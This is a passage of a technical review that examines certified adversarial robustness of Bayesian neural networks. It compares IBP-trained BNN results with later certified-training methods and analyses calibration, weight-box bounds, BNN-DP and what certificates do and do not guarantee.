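Wicker and colleagues describe their 50% on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the state of the art for adversarially trained ordinary networks, citing *CNN-Cert*. But *CNN-Cert* analyses networks after training, and Boopathy and colleagues evaluate it by its speed and the size of the safe radius it can prove. This makes it a poor benchmark for certified accuracy after robust training.

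The 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues are a better comparison. Their IBP-trained network had a clean accuracy of 70.16% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 50.02% at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, twice the BNN's radius. Any image that is safe at 2/255 is also safe at 1/255, so this network's certified accuracy at the BNN's radius would have been at least 50.02%. Gowal and colleagues also list a 2018 result by Wong and co-workers of 53.89% at 2/255. The BNN therefore had a lower certified accuracy than the best ordinary networks of three years earlier.

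Part of the gap may be due to verification. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver where they could, and IBP alone certified only 44.12% of images at 2/255. They did not report a figure at 1/255, so it is unclear which method would certify more images with the same verifier and radius.

On MNIST the radius is the same, and the gap is clearer. IBP alone certified 97.08% of images for the ordinary network, against about 75% for the BNN. A tighter verifier could not close this gap, because the BNN's accuracy under PGD was only about 80%, so the cause must lie in the network or its training. Gowal and colleagues used convolutional networks, while the BNN had a single fully connected hidden layer. Wicker and colleagues did not train an ordinary network of the same design with IBP, so their results do not separate the effect of Bayesian inference from the effect of using a small network. Elsewhere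 in his thesis, Wicker compares the two kinds of network without robust training. On MNIST, a BNN trained with VOGN had larger certified radii than the same architecture trained by gradient descent, so Bayesian inference does not always reduce certifiability.

Certified training of ordinary networks has since improved, mostly at small radii. Many recent methods combine IBP with PGD. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted sum of the IBP and PGD losses. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD loss with a term that trains the network's outputs on attacked images to match those of an adversarially trained "teacher" on clean images. These combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

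Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods with an automated search. For each method, they looked for all the settings at which clean or certified accuracy could improve only if the other fell, rather than choosing a single setting. The table includes selected settings for two of these methods, IBP and MTL-IBP.

| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Source | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
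|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wicker and colleagues, 2021 | BNN, SWAG with IBP | not stated | about 75% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | IBP | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Wicker and colleagues, 2021 | BNN, SWAG with IBP | about 60% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | IBP | 70.16% | 50.02% |
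| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | IBP | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% |
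| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At the BNN's radius of 1/255, AD-CERT would certify at least 65% of CIFAR-10 images. The 2026 results all come from a seven-layer convolutional network and a verifier that can take many minutes per image, so they do not measure how a better likelihood would affect the small BNN of 2021.

At 8/255, well-tuned IBP is within half a point of AD-CERT, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. SortNet, which Melis and colleagues list at 40.39%, is an exception. It uses a special architecture whose output can never change faster than its input. The recent figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test set, which they describe as common practice in the field. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the results on CIFAR-10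 were almost always worse.

They also found that plain IBP training, which has a parameter like $\lambda$ to weight the clean loss, did better with more emphasis on clean images than earlier work had used. In the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues tried only three values of $\lambda$ and mainly discussed its effect on robustness, so a better balance between clean and certified accuracy may be possible for BNNs too.

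### Does robust training improve uncertainty?

Wicker and colleagues also report that robust training can improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Wicker and colleagues do not report this or any other calibration error.

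The paper tested uncertainty on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. A good model should be unsure about them. The researchers showed FashionMNIST clothing to BNNs trained on MNIST digits, and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset to BNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly across the classes.

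On MNIST, IBP training made every BNN less certain about the clothing while leaving it confident about digits. It also consistently lowered a second measure, the average softmax probability on out-of-distribution images divided by the average on ordinary test images, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, BNNs trained with the standard likelihood were more confident about house numbers than about the kinds of objects they were trained on. IBP training reversed this for NoisyAdam and VOGN but not for SWAG. The 50% certificate and the better response to unfamiliar images therefore come from different models.

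IBP training also raised entropy on CIFAR-10 in general. Wicker and colleagues read this as a possible sign of better calibration, since the models were right only about 60% of the time. But higher entropy can also mean that a model is underconfident. Suppose two models each classify 60% of images correctly. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The first model is perfectly calibrated with an entropy of 1.55, while the second has a higher entropy of 1.99 and a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

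There is also a problem with the entropy formula. The text refers to the entropy of the posterior predictive, but the printed formula averages the entropies of the individual networks. With $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, the two are related by:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\sigma(f^w(x)))\right] \;\le\; H\left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[\sigma(f^w(x))\right]\right)$$

The left side is the printed formula, and the right side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Their difference measures how much the networks disagree. For example, if two networks are each certain of a different class, the printed formula gives zero, but their averaged prediction is split evenly and has entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experiments used the printed formula, they left out this disagreement, which is the main reason to use a BNN to estimate uncertainty.

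The choice of prior complicates comparisons between inference methods. Wicker and colleagues often found the default prior variance too small for good uncertainty estimates and scaled it up, by a factor of 10 for NoisyAdam and 500 for HMC on MNIST. In his thesis, Wicker lists the influence of the prior as an open question. The thesis repeats the robustness experiments but not those on out-of-distribution images.

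Later work makes a link between robust training and calibration plausible. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks on small vision tasks and found that calibration error closely tracked the sharpness of the loss surface throughout training. Sharpness here means how strongly the loss surface curves as the weights change. They showed mathematically that both quantities are controlled by the margins between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. A training objective that favoured robust margins and a smoother loss improved calibration on new data without reducing accuracy. It does not use certified bounds, however, so the result does not establish how IBP training affects a BNN's calibration. *LiST* (2026) also aims to make networks both robust and calibrated, by controlling their Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the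 output can change with the input.

A model that is well calibrated on clean images may also be poorly calibrated under attack. The main text of the 2021 paper mentions entropy measurements on adversarial examples, but the supplement does not contain them. The certificate in Theorem 1 covers only the predicted class, so with two classes an attacker might lower the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 while the certificate still holds. *CalCErt* (2026) addresses this problem for medical image classifiers, where doctors may act on the stated confidence. It bounds how far confidence can move under a small change to the input, then combines that bound with calibration measured on clean data to obtain an upper bound on the calibration error in each confidence group. The method works on ordinary pretrained networks and measures changes in the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between images,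 so its bounds do not apply directly to the $\ell_\infty$ attacks in the BNN experiments.

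## What exactly is guaranteed, and how do later certification methods compare?

Theorem 1 applies to a specific set of $N$ networks. The certificate holds with certainty if a user draws the weights once and uses the same networks for every prediction. If the system draws new weights each time, the predictions come from networks the user has not checked. Wicker and colleagues say that standard concentration inequalities, such as Chernoff's bound, can then be used to obtain confidence intervals. These inequalities limit how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

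They do not work out such an interval, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one for two classes. Let $L(w)$ be the IBP lower bound on the true class's probability in the network with weights $w$, valid for every input in the ball. If the $N$ draws are independent, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_w[L(w)] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(w_i) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

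Suppose the lower bounds of 100 sampled networks average 0.65. With 95% confidence, their average over the whole posterior is at least 0.528, so no input in the ball can change the posterior's average prediction. With 1,000 networks, it is at least 0.611. But the next prediction will use another finite sample. If the posterior average is 0.611, the same inequality gives at most about an 8.5% chance that the lower bounds of 100 fresh networks average 0.5 or less. Successive HMC samples are not independent, so they need a different inequality.

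### How the authors later described the work

Two papers from 2023 make the 2021 guarantee sound weaker than it is. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the 2021 paper "does not develop or study methods for analyzing or guaranteeing their robustness", though all four of them co-wrote it. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023), which Laurenti also co-wrote, lists the 2021 paper among statistical approaches that return no formal guarantees.

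The first description overlooks Theorem 1, a method for guaranteeing robustness that produced the certified accuracies of up to 75%. The second is fair only when the weights change between predictions. Adams and colleagues note that HMC predictions average a finite set of networks, and say their own formal method can handle this case. Both 2023 papers aim to provide guarantees for an entire continuous posterior, which the 2021 paper did not offer, and this probably explains the wording of the two descriptions.

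### The share of safe networks and the safety of the average

A BNN can be robust in two senses. Let $T$ be the set of inputs an attacker may choose and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness, which earlier work calls probabilistic safety, is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is safe for every input in $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\left(f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\right)$$

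For a BNN classifier, decision robustness requires the final, averaged prediction to favour the correct class at every input in $T$. Theorem 1 certifies this for a finite sample.

A high value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ does not ensure a robust decision. Suppose 97% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 throughout $T$, and the other 3% give it zero. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.97, but the average probability of the true class is about 0.495, so if there are two classes, the decision is wrong. A decision can also be robust when many of the individual networks are not.

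Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Their method searches for regions of weight space in which every network is safe:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and build a box around it by letting each weight vary within a margin.
2. Propagate the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together.
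3. Keep the weight box if every output that could result is acceptable.
4. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept, provided that they do not overlap.

The second step needs a small change to IBP, because each weight now has a range too. The smallest and largest products of a weight and an input occur at the endpoints of their ranges, so IBP computes all four combinations. For example, the hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5)$ outputs between 0.3 and 0.7 when $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the weight can vary from 1.9 to 2.1 instead of being fixed at 2, the output range widens to 0.26 to 0.76.

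In 2023 Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. They use an attack such as PGD on one network to find a candidate adversarial input, then try to prove that every network in a weight box gives an unacceptable output on that input.

### Boxes of weights for the averaged prediction

The 2023 paper also gives bounds for decision robustness. It takes disjoint weight boxes $J_1, \dots, J_n$, finds the lowest probability of class $c$ over each box and all permitted inputs, and weights that value by the box's posterior mass $P(J_i)$. For the part of the posterior outside the boxes, it assumes the worst, which for a softmax probability is zero:

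$$D^L_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(J_i) \min_{x \in T,\; w \in J_i} \sigma_c(f^w(x)) \;+\; 0 \cdot \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(J_i)\Big)$$

The upper bound uses the maximum over each box and assumes a probability of one outside the boxes. Both bounds then go through the same check as in Theorem 1. In practice, bounds from IBP or LBP replace the exact minima and maxima.

Suppose there are two classes, and the true class has a probability of at least 0.7 throughout every box. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, the true class's lower bound is 0.63 and the other class's upper bound is 0.37, so the proof succeeds. If they hold 60%, the bounds are 0.42 and 0.58, and the proof fails. In this example, the boxes must hold more than about 71% of the posterior for the proof to succeed.

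For a posterior of $N$ equally weighted samples, Wicker and colleagues set the width of the boxes to zero. Each box then contains one network and has mass $1/N$, and no posterior mass lies outside the boxes. The formula becomes the average of the networks' lower bounds. With IBP, this is the calculation in Theorem 1, so the 2023 framework includes the 2021 certificate as a special case.

A Gaussian posterior is much harder to cover. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent weights and a box covers 99% of each weight's distribution. The box then holds $0.99^{1000}$ of the posterior, or about 0.004%. To hold half, it would have to cover 99.93% of each weight's distribution, or about 3.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A box that wide contains many poor networks, so the worst prediction inside it may be useless. Narrower boxes give better bounds but hold less of the posterior.

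### Robust training and certification together

Training and certification are separate steps, which Wicker and colleagues combined in their 2023 paper. They used the 2021 likelihood to train a convolutional BNN with 471,000 parameters on two classes of German traffic signs, roadworks warnings and 50 km/h limits. At a radius of 2/255, they report certifying 53.8% of 250 test images. Without robust training, they could not certify any of the images they tested.

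Robust training reduced accuracy from 98% to 72%. The certified accuracy of 53.8% is modest, since with balanced classes a network that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 50%. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy is too low for deployment.

It is unclear how their formula produced these certificates. They used three weight boxes with a margin of three standard deviations. If the 471,000 weights have independent Gaussian distributions, the three boxes together hold less than $10^{-500}$ of the posterior. The lower bound for every class should then be practically zero and the upper bound practically one, which would certify nothing. The researchers do not report how much posterior mass their boxes covered. They may have averaged the bounds over the boxes as if no mass lay outside, but they do not describe doing so.

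The same question arises for their study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They divided the possible encounters between two aircraft into 1.8 million regions and analysed the 40 BNNs that issue turning advice. They report that 74.0% of the regions were safe, meaning $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98, and 20.6% were unsafe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.05. A lower bound above 0.98 requires boxes that hold at least 98% of the posterior. But they used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, which would hold less than $10^{-26}$ of a Gaussian posterior over roughly 5,000 independent weights. Results for HMC samples avoid this problem because the boxes around those samples have zero width.

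The 2023 bounds limit the averaged probabilities as well as the predicted class. They can therefore certify uncertainty by proving that no small change to an unfamiliar image can make the BNN confident about it. On the traffic-sign network, Wicker and colleagues report certifying that no class's probability could exceed 0.55 for 398 of 400 images of random noise and eight of ten nonsense signs. These results used the same weight boxes, so the doubt about covered mass applies to them too.

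### Averaging one layer at a time

Another way to handle a Gaussian posterior is to cut off its tails. According to Adams and colleagues, a 2021 method by Berrada and co-workers keeps only the values of each weight within a chosen number of standard deviations of its mean, then looks for the worst case over the remaining weights, so the guarantee covers only the truncated distribution. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units each, a cut at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior.

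BNN-DP avoids this by working backwards through the network and averaging over the weights of one layer at a time. "DP" stands for dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into a chain of smaller ones. Let $z$ be the values entering a layer, with a constant 1 appended so that the matrix $W_k$ can include the biases. For a classifier with ReLU units, Adams and colleagues define:

$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_K}\left[\sigma(W_K z)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\left[V_k\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1} z)\right)\right]$$

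The first function gives the average prediction when $z$ is the input to the last layer. Each further step moves one layer closer to the network's input, and $V_0(x)$ is the posterior predictive. The recursion works because the approximate posterior treats the weights of different layers as independent.

The functions are too complicated to calculate exactly, so BNN-DP encloses each one between simpler functions made of linear pieces. Gaussian weights help here. For a fixed $z$, the sum entering a hidden unit is also Gaussian, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The average output of a ReLU unit then has an exact formula, where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution:

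$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$$

For example, suppose a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ has a weight $w$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. Its average output over $w$ is between 0.90 and 1.10. A weight box extending three standard deviations on either side of the mean includes every $w$ from −0.5 to 2.5, so the output can range from 0 to 2.75. Most of that range comes from unlikely values of $w$, which affect the average only in proportion to their probability.

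BNN-DP still has to divide up the possible values inside the network, but it does this for units instead of weights. The first layer of an MNIST network with 512 hidden units has about 400,000 weights but only 512 outputs to track.

The table shows selected results from Adams and colleagues. Each entry is the largest radius at which the method could prove the prediction safe, averaged over 100 test images.

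| Network | BNN-DP, whole posterior | Berrada, cut at 5 standard deviations | Berrada, cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| FashionMNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

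For the fully connected networks, BNN-DP certified larger radii while covering the whole posterior, and was much faster. On regression tasks, where the aim is to bound a numerical output, its bounds were tighter by one to four orders of magnitude. Berrada's method reached larger radii on the convolutional networks, but Adams and colleagues attribute this to the method covering a smaller share of the posterior as networks grow. The CIFAR-10 radii are tiny for both methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest is about a twentieth of one brightness step.

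The MNIST radii of 0.013 to 0.015 that Adams and colleagues report for one hidden layer are not directly comparable with the test radius of 0.1 in the 2021 paper. Adams and colleagues trained their networks with ordinary variational inference, and the 2021 networks trained with the standard likelihood had a certified accuracy of zero at 0.1. Adams and colleagues also report average radii, whereas the 2021 paper reports the share of images that pass at one fixed radius. A fair comparison would apply BNN-DP to a posterior trained with the robust likelihood.

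The two guarantees also cover different predictors. BNN-DP bounds the average over infinitely many weight settings, which a deployed BNN usually approximates with a finite sample. Suppose BNN-DP proves that the true class has an average probability of at least 0.55 throughout the ball. Ten sampled networks could still average less than 0.5 at some input in it, so the guarantee for those ten is again only probabilistic. Saving the ten networks and checking them with Theorem 1 gives a narrower guarantee, but it applies to the exact system in use.

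### Random inputs instead of worst cases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that an average over the posterior can hide rare but serious failures. They use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases (the worst quarter when $\alpha = 0.25$). Their method samples inputs and weights, records the outputs and calculates a margin of error that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

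For classification, they score each outcome by the highest probability of any wrong class minus that of the correct class, so a negative score means a correct answer. On FashionMNIST, with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average score was −0.19 over all cases but 0.89 in the worst quarter, each with a margin of error of 0.1. The BNN was confidently wrong in many cases, although the overall average alone would have suggested that it coped with the noise.

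The drawback is that an attacker does not choose inputs at random. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found a score of −0.999 even in the worst quarter of cases with noise of up to 0.1. In the 2021 experiments, PGD attacks with the same radius left SWAG, trained in the standard way, with less than 40% accuracy. The networks differ, but the contrast is unsurprising because random noise rarely pushes hundreds of pixels in the most harmful direction at once.

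This also affects their comparison with BNN-DP. On MNIST, they report an interval 0.1 wide after about four seconds, against 1.57 after 25 seconds for BNN-DP. But their interval describes an average over random inputs, while BNN-DP's must hold for every input in the ball, which is a harder problem. Their interval therefore suits natural disturbances such as sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

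### What any certificate leaves out

Even a proof that covers every input in the ball does not show whether the input at its centre has already been altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, and that the prediction may already be wrong. For example, an attacker could change an image by more than $\varepsilon$, and the altered image might then pass certification with its false label.

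Certified robust accuracy avoids part of this problem because it counts only test images that the model classifies correctly. In deployment the correct label is unknown, so a system can only check that its prediction is stable. Certified accuracy on test data indicates how often stable predictions are likely to be correct, provided new inputs resemble the test set.

The choice of norm also affects which changes a certificate covers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an MNIST certificate covers a change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels, which has a Euclidean length of 2.8, but not a change of 0.2 to a single pixel, which has a length of only 0.2. Rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels by large amounts without changing its meaning, so this kind of certificate rarely covers rotations or shifts. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn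 where not to search, and recommend giving access only to trusted users.

They also accept that partial protection improves security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. This is a reason to describe certificates precisely, though a precise claim can still be useful. For the 2021 method, such a claim would be that a particular set of saved networks, taken together, will give the same class to every image whose pixels all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those in a given image. This covers any attack that stays within that limit, including ones not yet invented. An operator who expects rotated signs or stickers would still need other protection.
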